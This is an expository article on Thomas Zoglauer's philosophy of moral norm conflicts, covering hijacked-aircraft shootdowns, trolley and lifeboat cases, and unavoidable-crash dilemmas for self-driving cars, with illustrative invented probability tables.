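# Thomas Zoglauer on self-driving cars and unavoidable crashes

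## Zoglauer's writings on conflicts between lives

Thomas Zoglauer (born 1960) is a German philosopher at the Brandenburg University of Technology in Cottbus. He writes on conflicts between moral norms, including those in which one person survives only if another dies. In *Ethische Konflikte zwischen Leben und Tod* (Ethical Conflicts between Life and Death), Zoglauer (2017) discusses hijacked aircraft, runaway trams and overfull lifeboats, and devotes a few pages to self-driving cars that cannot avoid hitting someone. Such a car faces an unavoidable-crash dilemma, in which every manoeuvre open to it will injure or kill a person. Its accident algorithm is the part of the software that determines in advance what it will do. In June 2017 the German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving published twenty rules, some of which concern the choice of victims.

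Zoglauer trained in the sciences before turning to ethics. According to frommann-holzboog's *Thomas Zoglauer*, the author page of the press that published his early books, he studied mathematics, physics and philosophy at Stuttgart and earned his doctorate in 1991 with a critique of the structuralist theory of science, which describes scientific theories as set-theoretical structures. He has taught at Cottbus since 1993 and became a lecturer in philosophy there in 1998. An undated bookseller's note, Lesehits' *Peter Klimczak*, lists his later posts as adjunct professor at Cottbus and lecturer at Freiburg and Stuttgart.

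### Norms that collide

His habilitation of 1997, the second thesis that German universities traditionally expect of a future professor, appeared in 1998 as *Normenkonflikte* (Norm Conflicts). A norm conflict is a case in which two valid moral or legal norms both apply and nobody can obey both. The press's description of the book, frommann-holzboog's *Thomas Zoglauer: Normenkonflikte*, lists case studies from several fields: Kant's prohibition of lying, organ transplants, civil disobedience, the trials over the shootings at the Berlin Wall, and clashes of values in the assessment of new technology. The Wall is an easy one to picture. Border guards had orders to stop fugitives, if need be by shooting, and the norm against killing forbade it. (The courts also had to decide whether such orders were valid norms at all.)

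Conflicts like this pose a logical problem as well as a moral one. Suppose that one norm makes A obligatory, another makes B obligatory, and circumstances make it impossible to do both. Two further principles seem harmless. The first is that obligations add up, so if A and B are each obligatory, doing both is obligatory. The second is that "ought" implies "can", so whatever is obligatory must be possible. It follows that doing both A and B is possible, which contradicts the initial assumption. Avoiding the contradiction requires giving up one of the two obligations or one of the two principles.

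Philosophers disagree about how to handle conflicts between moral norms. In a review of a book by the philosopher Guntolf Herzberg, Zoglauer (2013), in *Rezension*, set out two of the best-known proposals. The British philosopher W. D. Ross argued in 1930 that duties bind only prima facie, meaning unless a weightier duty opposes them. In a conflict, the agent weighs the two norms and follows the higher one. The other norm remains valid, but only one of the two obligations demands action. The "dirty hands" model, which goes back to the American political philosopher Michael Walzer, leaves both norms in full force, so whoever acts must break one and incur guilt. Zoglauer illustrates this with the plank of Carneades, an ancient example in which two shipwrecked men struggle for a piece of wood that can carry only one. Pushing the other man off is morally wrong but necessary for survival, and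 any justification must come from outside morality. The survivor then feels remorse for breaking the norm.

Ross's procedure works only if one norm outweighs the other. It fails in William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, when a mother in a concentration camp must give up one of her children. The philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus, whom Zoglauer cites on this scene, saw it as a symmetrical conflict, in which the reasons on each side balance exactly and there is no rational ground for preferring either choice. This is a moral dilemma in the strict sense. Writers on self-driving cars use the word more loosely, for any situation in which every manoeuvre does harm, even if there are good reasons to prefer one of them.

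Which norm ranks higher depends on the kind of ethics a person applies. Consequentialists judge an act by its results. The standard example is utilitarianism, the theory of Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, under which people should bring about the greatest total well-being. Proponents of duty-based (or deontological) ethics, classically Immanuel Kant, judge an act by whether it respects certain rules and duties. *Was autonomes Fahren mit Ethik zu tun hat*, a 2019 Hochschule Osnabrück blog post on the ethics of automated driving, deliberately simplifies the difference: for a consequentialist the end may justify the means, but in duty-based ethics it generally does not when the means violate rules or duties.

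The two approaches conflict in the trolley problem, a family of thought experiments that began with the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson. Knoepffler, of the ethics centre at Jena, uses one version in lecture slides on automated driving. Five men are working on a railway track with loud machines, so nobody can warn them that a train is approaching. A bystander could throw a switch to send the train onto another track, where it would kill a drunken man who also cannot be warned. A consequentialist would throw the switch because one death is better than five. A strict follower of the duty not to harm others has a reason not to, because throwing it would kill a man who was in no danger. Many people who otherwise think in terms of duties would still throw it, and much of the literature is about why. Knoepffler then asks whether engineers may program a system to save five people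 rather than one.

In his review of Herzberg's book, Zoglauer remarks that thought experiments heavily simplify the surrounding circumstances, and that the trolley problem leaves them out altogether. He considers it a strength of the book that most of its cases are real, many of them from concentration camps and the Gulag, because in these cases the complications and the state of the people involved matter for the moral judgement.

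### The books of 2007 and 2017

*Normenkonflikte* covered life and death as one field among several. *Tödliche Konflikte* (Deadly Conflicts), published by Omega in Stuttgart in 2007, has the narrower subtitle "moral action between life and death". The 2017 book also has "between life and death" in its title. Its ten chapters cover subjects including torture to save lives, the shooting down of hijacked aircraft, trams and triage, shipwreck, assisted dying, embryo research, robots, war and terrorism. The last chapter is about how to handle norm conflicts in general.

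According to the table of contents, about four of the roughly 250 pages of text in Zoglauer's book are on moral dilemmas with self-driving cars, starting on page 162. The chapters on torture and on war are each more than twenty pages long. The car is only the opening case in the chapter on robot ethics, whose other headings cover whether robots can act morally, laws for robots, drones and "killer robots", and the responsibility gap, the worry that nobody answers for what an autonomous machine does.

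It is unclear how much the later book reworks the earlier one. The overlap in their titles suggests some continuity, but the contents list has no reference to a previous edition. The robot chapter is probably new, since philosophers began seriously discussing crash dilemmas for self-driving cars only in the 2010s, and Zoglauer published a piece on robotics, neuroprosthetics and responsibility in 2016, a year before the book. The printer's file is dated 2 August 2017, some weeks after the Ethics Commission's rules came out, so he had little time to take account of them.

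He does not seem to have returned to cars at any length. The KOBV library network's server lists fourteen of his publications at Cottbus, from 2009 to 2017. The first ten include an entry called "Normenkonflikt" (2013), a review of Marie-Luise Raters's book on the moral dilemma (2014) and the 2016 robotics piece, but none has self-driving cars in its title. A later volume with the media scholar Peter Klimczak, *Truth and Fake in the Post-Factual Digital Age*, is about fake news, according to its description at Lesehits.

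Reviewers' opinions of these books are hard to find. The publisher frommann-holzboog quotes an unnamed reviewer of *Normenkonflikte* who praises the number and variety of the examples and thinks they make the work vivid for very different groups of readers. The quotation is promotional and concerns the book's presentation, not its argument. *Rezension* (2009) is a three-page review of *Tödliche Konflikte* in the journal *Totalitarismus und Demokratie*, to which Zoglauer has also contributed reviews.

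### Reflective equilibrium and a minimal morality

The closing chapter of the 2017 book opens with the method of reflective equilibrium, which Zoglauer had recommended for years. In a footnote to the Herzberg review, he refers readers to the 1998 and 2007 books for its application to norm conflicts. He gives his reasons in the review, which is free to read online.

Herzberg argued that people in mortal danger need a different standard from people in normal life, where rules hold without exception. In an extreme situation, rules hold only prima facie, and the agent has to judge the particular case, with room for intuition and sympathy. Even the principle of harming no one then applies only if there is no compelling reason to break it. Herzberg called the result a "fuzzy ethics", in which an act can be both right and wrong. Zoglauer finds the approach innovative and promising but objects to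 most of its implications.

He first objects that intuitions are unreliable and that nobody decides by them alone, since even people who claim to judge each case afresh use rules of thumb. Rules also guide people who cannot take in every feature of a situation, especially when they must decide quickly. And if one person breaks a rule, others will follow.

Zoglauer puts the most weight on the example of the ticking bomb. Terrorists have hidden a bomb, one of them is in custody, and the police consider torture. This is an extreme situation by Herzberg's definition, since lives are in acute danger. Zoglauer asks why such a situation could not justify torturing a guilty person if it can justify sacrificing innocent people. He wants to show that an emergency could override any limit in a morality of extreme situations, and he says he is not arguing for torture. Herzberg's demand that others be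 able to agree to the decision does not rule torture out, because many citizens, particularly in the United States, regard it as a legitimate means of preventing attacks.

Zoglauer proposes turning the exceptions into rules that state clearly when someone may break a norm and what that person may then do. The existing system of rules would become more detailed and cover emergencies too, making a separate morality for them unnecessary.

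Reflective equilibrium is a way of finding those finer rules. The American philosopher John Rawls described an early form of it in 1951. One starts with general rules and considered judgements about particular cases, compares them, and revises whichever is easier to give up until the two agree. Zoglauer stresses that rules and intuitions have equal weight. For him, applying a rule without regard to the particular case is as bad as trusting intuition alone. Rules need a basis in intuitions, and a judgement can stand only if it also holds for other cases of the same kind.

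In an invented example, a woman who accepts the rule "keep your promises" has promised to meet a friend at noon. On the way she finds an injured cyclist and nobody else in sight. She is sure she ought to stop, but this judgement conflicts with the rule. Because she would judge the same way in every similar case, she changes the rule to "keep your promises unless someone is in serious danger and you can help."

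She then tries the new rule on other cases. Suppose she had promised to bring the friend his insulin. Under the exception, she would go to the cyclist while the friend fell into a coma, so the rule needs a further clause that compares the two dangers. On another occasion, she notices that she feels less obliged to stop for a foreigner. She can find no general rule she would defend that supports the difference, so she drops the intuition. She reaches equilibrium when no further case disturbs the fit between her rules and her judgements, though a new case may later disturb it.

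Zoglauer's criticism of Herzberg raises a difficulty for Zoglauer's own view. If intuitions are as prone to error as he holds, it is not obvious why they should count for as much as rules. Requiring a judgement to extend to similar cases rules out whims, such as the woman's feeling about the foreigner, but not mistakes that a person makes consistently. Someone who approves of torture in every ticking-bomb case has a general judgement and can write it down as a precise exception. Clear exceptions prevent a slow drift from one case to the next, but being clear does not guarantee that they are good.

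The remaining headings of the 2017 chapter suggest a wider test. They move from moral intuitions to the step "from local to global" equilibrium, then to coherence, moral relativism and finally "Minimalmoral", a minimal morality. Other philosophers similarly distinguish a narrow equilibrium, which fits rules to judgements about cases, from a wide one, which also takes in general moral theories and knowledge about people and society. Coherence requires the parts to support each other as well as avoid contradiction. For example, a rule about promises gains support if the idea of respect for persons that explains it also explains the rules about lying and theft.

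Relativism is the next problem. Two people who begin with different intuitions may arrive at two coherent systems that disagree about whether one may kill an innocent person to save others, and coherence alone cannot decide between them. Zoglauer's answer is presumably a minimal morality, a small stock of norms that any acceptable system would have to contain. He knew one version of the idea well, since Zoglauer (2006), in *Rezension*, had reviewed Wulf Kellerwessel's study of Walzer's moral philosophy, including Walzer's "moral minimalism", the view that very different moral cultures share a thin common core. It is uncertain whether he took the idea from Walzer.

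That core is most likely the prohibition on harming others. In the Herzberg review, Zoglauer quotes Mill's claim that the rules forbidding people to hurt one another matter more to human well-being than any others, because without them everyone would see a probable enemy in everyone else. People with many different convictions can accept such a core. It rules out many acts, but it gives no guidance when every available act will harm somebody.

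## Hijacked aircraft and runaway trams: may lives be counted?

Section 14(3) of the German Aviation Security Act of January 2005 allowed the air force to shoot down an airliner that hijackers were about to fly into a building. The innocent passengers would die either way, but if the air force held fire, the people in the building would die too. The Act was a response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and to an incident in January 2003, when an armed man in a small aircraft circled above Frankfurt and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. He turned out to be confused and acting alone, and he landed peacefully after getting the telephone call he had demanded.

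Shooting the aircraft down was the last of several steps. Fighter pilots first had to observe it and try to warn and reroute it. If that failed, they could force it off course, force it to land or fire warning shots. Only the defence minister or a deputy could order it shot down, and only if the hijackers evidently meant to kill people with the aircraft and nothing else would stop them. Six people brought a constitutional complaint, arguing that as frequent flyers they might one day be on board.

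### The judgment of 2006

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* gives two grounds for declaring the power void. The first concerns the division of powers. The German constitution lets the armed forces help in disasters, but not with military weapons, and this was enough to void the whole clause. The second ground, which made the case famous, is the right to life read together with the guarantee of human dignity.

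According to the court, dignity forbids the state to turn a person into a "mere object". The passengers and crew of a hijacked aircraft cannot control their situation or escape it. If the state shoots the aircraft down, it alone decides whether they live, and it kills them as a means of saving others. The court saw no such objection to shooting down an unmanned aircraft, or one with only the attackers on board. Attackers have chosen their actions and can stop at any time, so the state treats them as responsible people when it makes them bear the consequences.

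Defenders of the Act had argued that people who board an aircraft accept the risk of being shot down. The court called this a preposterous fiction. Others had argued that hijacked passengers become part of the weapon, but the court objected that this treats human beings as parts of a thing. A third argument was that citizens may have a duty to sacrifice their lives for the community. The court left open whether such a duty exists, because it could apply at most to attacks meant to destroy the state and its legal order, and the Act also covered attacks by ordinary criminals and disturbed people. The state does have a duty to protect the people on the ground, but it may do so only by constitutional means, and the passengers have a claim to protection as well.

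The Federal Constitutional Court rejected the argument that the passengers are doomed anyway, because life and dignity have the same protection however little time a person has left. It also doubted that anyone on the ground could know that the passengers were doomed. The pilots' association Vereinigung Cockpit had testified that there is a limit to how close interceptors can get, that the hijackers' aims can usually only be guessed at until the end, and that an order to fire might therefore come too early. The cabin crews' organisation added that messages from the cabin reach the decision-makers through the cockpit, with many chances for error, while the situation on board can change within seconds.

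The judgment limits what parliament may authorise but leaves open how a criminal court should treat a minister who gives the order to shoot anyway, or a pilot who obeys it. Thies (2007) focuses on this question in *Darf man von Terroristen gekaperte Flugzeuge abschießen?* (May One Shoot Down Aircraft Hijacked by Terrorists?), a one-page paper for a philosophy forum that lists Zoglauer's *Tödliche Konflikte* as reading. He finds no justification for the shot in self-defence, defence of others, solidarity or the ordinary law of necessity, which leaves only a "supra-legal" emergency. The people responsible would have to stand trial, and the court could find that they had acted unlawfully and without legal excuse, yet decline to punish them if they had weighed the matter carefully and chosen the lesser evil. Thies does not want a statute to regulate any of this.

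The possible exception for attacks on the state itself resembles Michael Walzer's idea of a "supreme emergency", which Zoglauer describes in his review of Herzberg's book. Walzer holds that rules bind without exception until the danger to a community's survival and deepest values crosses a threshold, after which a utilitarian weighing of goods applies. He used the idea to defend the Royal Air Force's bombing of German cities in the Second World War, but a single hijacked airliner would hardly pose so great a danger.

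### Weighing and counting

German lawyers have a maxim for such cases that life may not be weighed against life. The lawyer Reichel thinks its absolute form makes it superficially clear but of limited use when somebody needs a practical answer. Part of the trouble is that the maxim covers both weighing lives and counting them. Weighing lives means treating one person's life as worth more than another's, for instance because one is younger. Counting lives means treating every life as equal and preferring the outcome in which fewer people die.

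The "doomed anyway" argument can be about the weight of lives or about their number. The first version gives a passenger with ten minutes left a weaker claim to protection than an office worker with forty years left. The court's reply, that short and long lives are protected equally, defeats this version. The second version counts each person as one. Suppose there are 100 people in the aircraft and 500 in the building. If the air force holds fire, 600 die, and if it shoots, 100 die. The court's reply doesn't answer this version, so the case against it must rest on the uncertainty or on the objection to using people.

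Uncertainty alone does not refute counting lives, because the calculation can include probabilities. Let p be the probability that the hijackers will hit the building, and assume that otherwise everyone survives. Holding fire then leads to 600p deaths on average, while shooting leads to 100, so counting favours shooting when p exceeds one in six. If p were one in five, the air force would be shooting down an airliner that would most likely land safely, as the Frankfurt hijacker did. A defender of counting can reply that ministers panic and misjudge probabilities, so a sensible rule would set a much higher threshold. But the passengers' right to live would still depend on an estimate.

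### The tram and the tools for judging it

In his 2017 book, Zoglauer follows the chapter on the Aviation Security Act with one on "moral conflicts with aircraft and trams", which contains three tram examples. He discusses two standard tram cases in a review of Marcel Baumann's book on terrorism, published the same year. Zoglauer writes that if a tram's brakes fail and five people are in its way, any reasonable person will divert it onto a siding, where it will kill one person. But he writes that nobody will push a fat bystander off a bridge to stop the tram. Both actions would kill one person to save five, so something other than the numbers must explain why people treat the cases differently.

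Many people hold that the duty not to harm others outweighs the duty to help. Read strictly, this non-harm principle (*Nicht-Schädigungs-Prinzip*) requires a bystander to leave the switch alone, which contradicts Zoglauer's verdict. The driver of the tram is in a different position because he will kill somebody whichever track he takes. According to an argument that Hochschule Osnabrück (2019) credits to Judith Jarvis Thomson and that goes back to Philippa Foot, his duty not to kill five people is more stringent than his duty not to kill one, so he should steer towards the one. Zoglauer does not say in his short description whether the person diverting the tram is its driver or a bystander.

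Averting danger (*Gefahrenabwehr*) is the German legal term for the police's task of protecting people from threats. Applied to the tram, it separates the two cases better. Throwing the switch reduces an existing danger, whereas pushing the bystander is an attack on someone who has nothing to do with it, so the principle favours diverting the tram and rules out pushing. But measures against a danger normally fall on whoever causes it, and the man on the siding causes nothing. The danger from the tram is a good reason to divert it, but diverting it towards him needs a further reason.

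Counting lives is least controversial in triage, the sorting of patients when there is not enough treatment for all. In an example of Foot's, one patient needs the whole supply of a drug and five others could each survive on a fifth of it. Most people would give it to the five. This does not violate the non-harm principle, because the doctor kills nobody and the other patient dies of the disease. The two principles conflict if the doctor has to take a ventilator away from a patient who will die without it. Counting may still favour the transfer if the ventilator can then save several others in turn.

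Zoglauer himself explains the tram cases by the doctrine of double effect. In its usual form, this doctrine allows an act with a bad result if the act is permissible in itself, the agent does not intend the bad result either as an end or as a means, and the good result is important enough. In a footnote to the Baumann review, Zoglauer says that the person at the switch merely accepts the death on the siding as a side effect. A simple test is to imagine that the victim is absent. Diverting the tram would work just as well if the siding were empty, but the plan in the bridge case would fail because it needs the victim's body to stop the tram.

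By the same test, the airline passengers' deaths contribute nothing to the rescue, since shooting down the plane would protect the building equally well if the seats were empty. The court nevertheless held that the state would be killing them as a means, so a supporter of double effect could permit what the court forbade. Thies attributes this defence of the shot to the theologian Gerhard Beestermöller and answers it only with "no". Kasmann gives a reason for resisting it. In a case that Foot discusses, a surgeon can save a woman in labour only by crushing the skull of the child stuck in the birth canal. Crushing a skull is so close to killing that the surgeon can hardly call the death unintended. Kasmann says the same about firing an anti-tank weapon at an attacker in self-defence, and firing a missile at a full airliner seems no different. But steering a tram at a man on the track is also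 fairly close to killing him, and it is hard to say how close an act must be to killing before the death counts as intended.

What counts as a means is also disputed. Baumann argued that anyone who would throw the switch is prepared to kill an innocent person, and concluded that we are all terrorists. One of his cases was Paul Maxwell, a fifteen-year-old boat boy who died in 1979 when the IRA blew up Lord Mountbatten's boat. Zoglauer replies that Maxwell resembles the man on the bridge, because the attackers wanted his death as a means to their end. Yet he says in the same review that the IRA could have shot Mountbatten and spared the boy. If so, Maxwell's death did nothing to bring about Mountbatten's, and it was a means only if the bombers also wanted to spread fear by killing civilians, as Zoglauer believes terrorists generally do.

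The last part of the tram chapter concerns a "rescue drive with obstacles" and causal responsibility. The heading fits another of Foot's cases, in which rescuers are racing along a narrow road to save five people from the rising tide and a man is lying stuck in the way. The rescuers do not need him there, so his death would be a side effect, and double effect seems to let them drive on. Most people think they must stop. Causal responsibility could explain why, since the rescuers would kill the man by driving on, whereas the tide would kill the five if they stopped. By the same reasoning, a bystander should not throw the switch, because the failed brakes, rather than she, would cause the five deaths.

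That conclusion weakens if setting the switch is somebody's job. The tram case has a German forerunner, the switchman case, which Reichel traces to the criminal lawyers Karl Engisch and Hans Welzel. In Welzel's 1951 version, a railway official keeps a runaway goods wagon from hitting a crowded passenger train by diverting it onto a siding, where it kills three workers. If the official had stood by and let the wagon hit the train, he could not have escaped responsibility simply by blaming the wagon. Welzel held that the official was not culpable for diverting it, which does not imply that the three deaths were lawful.

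### The lifeboat

The man on the siding would have been safe if nobody had touched the switch, whereas people in a sinking lifeboat, or starving in one, already face a common threat. They form a community of danger (*Gefahrengemeinschaft*), and all of them may die if they do nothing. This seems to strengthen the case for sacrificing one of them, since that person may die even if spared.

In *Kannibalismus auf hoher See* (Cannibalism on the High Seas), a passage of the 2007 book, Zoglauer tells the story of the yacht *Mignonette*, which sank in a storm in July 1884, some 1,600 nautical miles from the Cape of Good Hope. The 2017 book uses the same heading again. Captain Thomas Dudley, the sailors Edwin Stephens and Edmund Brooks, and the seventeen-year-old cabin boy Richard Parker escaped in an open boat without fresh water. They caught some rain and one turtle. On the nineteenth day Dudley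 proposed drawing lots to decide whom they should kill and eat, but Brooks refused. Three days later Dudley killed Parker with Stephens's approval. The boy was the weakest and had been drinking seawater, and the two men expected him to die soon. The three survivors lived on his body for four days, and a ship picked them up on the fifth. An English court sentenced Dudley and Stephens to death for murder, and the Crown reduced the sentence to six months in prison.

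Zoglauer thinks the men deserve sympathy and that their urge to survive may have been stronger than any moral commandment. He considers the situation comparable to the tram case, except that one death saves three lives rather than five, but he doubts that the killing was necessary. Rescue might have come the next day, which would have made the killing pointless, or it might never have come, and everyone would have died anyway.

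The comparison is sound as far as the numbers go, but by the standard of his later footnote, Parker is much closer to the man on the bridge, because the others survived by eating him. Double effect therefore forbids killing him, even though the idea of a community of danger might allow it. Dudley and Stephens also came close to weighing lives when they picked the boy because he was weak and would probably die first, which is a form of the "doomed anyway" argument. In a lottery, each man would have counted equally. Herzberg thinks people in a community of danger should save as many as possible, and accepts killing an innocent person in an overfull lifeboat if all have agreed to draw lots. Zoglauer concedes that some sacrifice seems unavoidable in that example, but objects that Herzberg's method leaves unclear how far people may go.

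The people aboard a hijacked airliner and those at its target form an asymmetric community of danger. The same aircraft threatens both groups, but no lottery could save the passengers, since they die whatever the air force does. Those who favour shooting the aircraft down see this as a reason to do so, because it would kill nobody who could have lived. In the court's view, being doomed made the passengers more helpless and therefore more in need of protection.

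### The arguments for and against counting

The best argument for counting starts from equality. If every life has the same value, each gives a rescuer an equally strong reason to act, and five such reasons are together stronger than one. The philosophers Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon have developed a version that does not treat lives as quantities of some good. Suppose a rescuer can reach either of two drowning people but not both, so she tosses a coin. Then she notices a third person drowning beside one of them. If she still tosses the coin, his presence has made no difference to what she does, and he can complain that his life counted for nothing.

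Another argument appeals to what people would agree to in advance. Six track workers do not yet know where they will be standing when the tram comes. If nobody may divert it, each has a five-in-six chance of dying. If someone may, the chance falls to one in six, so all six have reason to agree to the diversion. But the chances are the same if one of the six will be standing on the bridge and the rule allows pushing that person off to stop the tram. Anyone who rejects pushing, as Zoglauer does, therefore cannot rely on this argument alone.

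Opponents of counting lives have two main objections. The first is Kant's principle that a person must never be treated merely as a means to other people's ends. The second is that losses to different people can't be added together. In a 1977 paper, the American philosopher John Taurek argued that nobody in these cases suffers five deaths. Each of the five stands to lose one life, just as the single person does, so the larger number is not a larger loss for anyone. Taurek would toss a coin to give everyone an even chance.

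On Kant's objection, it is wrong to push the man off the bridge, but the doctor may give the drug to the five patients. On Taurek's, the doctor should toss a coin, even when choosing between one patient and a thousand, and few people can accept that. Anyone who thinks the doctor should save the five already accepts that losses to different people can add up, so the case against killing one to save five must depend on how that person dies.

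This is roughly Zoglauer's position on the tram. He accepts counting when the one death is a side effect and rejects it when the rescue depends on that death. Such a rule fits his demand in the Herzberg review for exceptions with clear conditions. It is unclear from his reviews whether he would extend it to the airliner. In the Baumann review he sets a stricter condition, writing that under just-war doctrine civilian deaths are acceptable only if they are unintended, unavoidable, proportionate and unforeseeable. Whoever diverts the tram can see the man on the siding, so requiring deaths to be unforeseeable would make the diversion wrong too, and this requirement therefore cannot hold for trams.

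## The self-driving car that must hit someone

In his chapter on robot ethics, Zoglauer spends about seven pages on the responsibility gap, more than on self-driving cars. He gave his verdict on tram dilemmas in a review of a book about terrorism, so applying it to cars is an inference.

Rogetzer (2024), in *Ethische Aspekte beim Einsatz autonomer Fahrzeuge*, a Vienna master's thesis, quotes two of Zoglauer's general remarks that matter to anyone writing an accident algorithm. Zoglauer writes that ethics can at best set up rules of thumb that recommend an action, and elsewhere he calls norm conflicts alarmingly common. He doubts that anyone will ever devise a system of norms without contradictions. But software has to do something in every situation, and Rogetzer expects programmers to find solutions for nearly every possible crash before the car goes on sale. Rules of thumb leave hard cases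 to the judgement of the person present, and a driverless car has no driver to make that judgement.

### From the tram to the car

Suppose a car rounds a bend and three pedestrians are in its lane, too close for it to stop. It can brake in its lane and hit all three, or swerve onto the pavement and hit one person. Assume for the moment that anyone it hits will die.

In the tram analogy, the lane is the main track and the pavement is the siding. Swerving would save the three even if the pavement were empty, so the death there is a side effect, and Zoglauer's standard for trams allows the car to swerve. Foot's argument about the tram driver leads to the same result, because the car will also hit someone whatever it does. *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) compares Foot's driver with a surgeon who could kill one patient and use the organs to save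 five. Unlike the driver, the surgeon kills nobody if he does nothing, although he lets five people die.

The analogy helps less with a car version of the bridge case. Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair devised one for a 2025 book on regulating such dilemmas, which Hölzer (2025) reviews in *Enter Technico*. The brakes of an empty self-driving car fail as it approaches five pedestrians, and the only way to stop it is to steer a microcar with one passenger into its path. Paulo and Kirchmair consider this impermissible, like pushing the man off the bridge. But an empty microcar would stop the car just as well, so the passenger's death does nothing to save the five. The test that rules out the push therefore permits this sacrifice. A defender of double effect would have to reply that steering someone into a crash is so close to killing them that the death counts as intended, and the same problem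 arose with the airliner.

Even in the simple case of three against one, a self-driving car differs from a tram in several ways, including when the choice is made. Rogetzer imagines a driver who meets a family crossing on a red light. Within tenths of a second she must choose between hitting them, hitting an elderly couple on the pavement whom she had not noticed, and crashing into a wall. If she was sober and attentive, hardly anyone will blame her for a wrong choice. Zoglauer notes in his review of Herzberg that even duty-based ethics recognises excuses that reduce a person's responsibility. Programmers don't have this excuse and must justify their choice, because they make it at a desk, long before the crash. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's *Selbstfahrende Autos und Trolley-Probleme* also starts from the need to decide a car's crash behaviour in advance, and asks whether the car may offset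 potential victims against each other.

Zoglauer also points out in the review that even when an ethical solution has been found, fear and anguish make it hard for people to carry it out in an emergency. These emotions don't affect software, so in this respect a self-driving car fits the tidy thought experiment better than a human driver does.

The victims are also unknown when the programmers write the code. Like the six track workers, people equally likely to end up in any of the four places would all prefer a rule to swerve. But people's habits make some places likelier than others. A widower who walks alone on the pavement every morning bears much of the risk from such a rule and gains little, while a parent who takes two children across the road to school gains a lot. Although the rule doesn't specify a victim, the person on the pavement is a particular individual by the time the car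 turns towards him, as the airline passengers were when the minister had to decide.

### Invented odds and a whole fleet

In the thought experiment, the tram stays on its rails and everybody on the chosen track dies, but a car's software can only estimate what will happen. According to Matzner (2019), in *Autonome Trolleys und andere Probleme*, once a car is too close to brake in time, it is also less and less likely to be able to swerve in a controlled way without skidding.

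The figures below are invented. Suppose a pedestrian hit by the braking car has a 25 per cent chance of dying. A swerving car cannot brake as hard, so it hits the person on the pavement at a higher speed, and he has a 60 per cent chance of dying. In the last row, there is also a 30 per cent chance that all three jump clear.

| Assumptions (all figures invented) | Expected deaths if the car brakes in its lane | Expected deaths if it swerves | Better by counting |
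|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone hit dies | 3 | 1 | Swerve |
| Chance of death 25% after braking, 60% after swerving | 0.75 | 0.60 | Swerve |
| The same, with a 30% chance that the three jump clear | 0.525 | 0.60 | Brake |

Let *b* be each pedestrian's chance of dying if the braking car hits the group, *q* the chance that the three are still in the lane, and *s* the chance that the person on the pavement dies. Swerving kills fewer people on average only if *s* is smaller than 3*qb*. The moral principle is the same in every row, but a small change in a sensor's estimate is enough to reverse the choice. Zoglauer's verdict on the tram doesn't specify how sure the driver must be that the five would otherwise die.

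The manufacturer also decides for every car it sells. Zoglauer's method suits this kind of decision, because he accepts a judgement about a case only if it also holds for all cases of the same kind, and the same code will run in all of them. But the code will also run when the sensors mistake something else for three pedestrians. Matzner warns that software for deliberately driving into a wall or onto a pavement would need its own specially trained models, which would be dangerous if they were activated by mistake.

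Suppose, again with invented figures, that a fleet meets 20 real dilemmas a year like the one in the second row. Swerving then saves 0.15 lives each time, or three lives a year. If the software also swerves at 200 false alarms a year, and each of those swerves kills 0.02 people on average, four people die. The rule would be right in every real dilemma but would still cause one more death a year than it prevents, a problem that a tram driver at a single switch doesn't have.

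### Who answers for the machine

The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics forbids a robot from injuring a human being or, through inaction, allowing one to come to harm. A self-driving car cannot obey this law when a crash is unavoidable and every manoeuvre would injure somebody. Laws of this kind lead to the same norm conflicts as human morality, which raises the question of whether a machine can be responsible for breaking one.

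In *Roboterethik*, a paper for the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, Misselhorn regards autonomous machines as moral agents in a limited sense, to which people can delegate decisions. But she holds that they bear no moral responsibility, since they lack free will, intentions and knowledge, among other things. A responsibility gap opens when neither the programmers nor the users can fairly take the full blame for what a machine does. She concludes that decisions about human life in particular should not be left to machines.

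Rogetzer denies that cars decide anything autonomously, because whatever an electronic machine does follows from human programming. He counts clients, designers and testers among the programmers, so on his view many people are answerable for a crash. That is convincing if the car swerves because someone wrote a rule to save the larger group, but less so if the car has learned from millions of examples and nobody can tell why it swerved. The philosopher Andreas Matthias, who introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004, had such learning machines in mind.

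The gap is therefore often smallest in cases that resemble the trolley problem, where an explicit rule worked as planned and the people who wrote it can be asked to defend it. Matzner observes that lawyers who write about liability focus mostly on technical failure, including faulty programs, rather than on a wrong ethical choice by a program that works correctly. Nobody chose the death if a car kills someone on the pavement because it mistook a shadow for three people.

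Zoglauer discusses the gap directly after drones and "killer robots". In the debate about weapons, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that armies should not use autonomous weapons if nobody can justly be held responsible for the deaths they cause. The argument is weaker for cars, because a manufacturer can accept liability in advance and insure against it, so that victims receive compensation even if no individual was at fault. Compensation does not give people someone to blame, which they may reasonably want after a death, but they often have no one to blame after ordinary accidents either.

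### Whether trolley cases matter for vehicles

Matzner thinks trolley cases distract from the real ethics of driving. They depend on the car recognising an unavoidable crash in time and still having enough control to choose its victim. He cites simulations of real accidents which suggest that faster emergency braking could prevent up to half of them. In some of the others, the car might already be braking hard by the time it became clear that braking wouldn't prevent the crash. Meanwhile, the public hears less about who owns the traffic infrastructure, whether cities will design their roads for machines or for people, and who controls the data that cars collect. According to Matzner, the ethics chapter in one of the first comprehensive books on automated driving has only about a page on anything other than dilemmas.

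He also objects that writers on cars misuse Foot's example. Foot assumed that the driver should turn the tram, and asked why a judge may not execute an innocent man to prevent a riot that would kill five. The objection applies to anyone who takes the tram verdict on its own and turns it into code, but not to Zoglauer's review, which uses the tram in much the same way as Foot did, by comparing it with a second case, the bridge.

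Keeling defends trolley cases against four charges. To the first, that they will never happen, he replies that physicists learn about real gases from the ideal gas law, although no gas is ideal. Trolley cases likewise isolate the features that make an act right or wrong. Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd, and a self-driving car could save the crowd by accelerating into him and deflecting the skid. If avoiding harm were all that mattered, the car would have to kill him. Keeling thinks it may brake instead, so something besides the amount of harm must matter. The example is also awkward for double effect, because imagining the victim absent doesn't help when there would be no danger without him.

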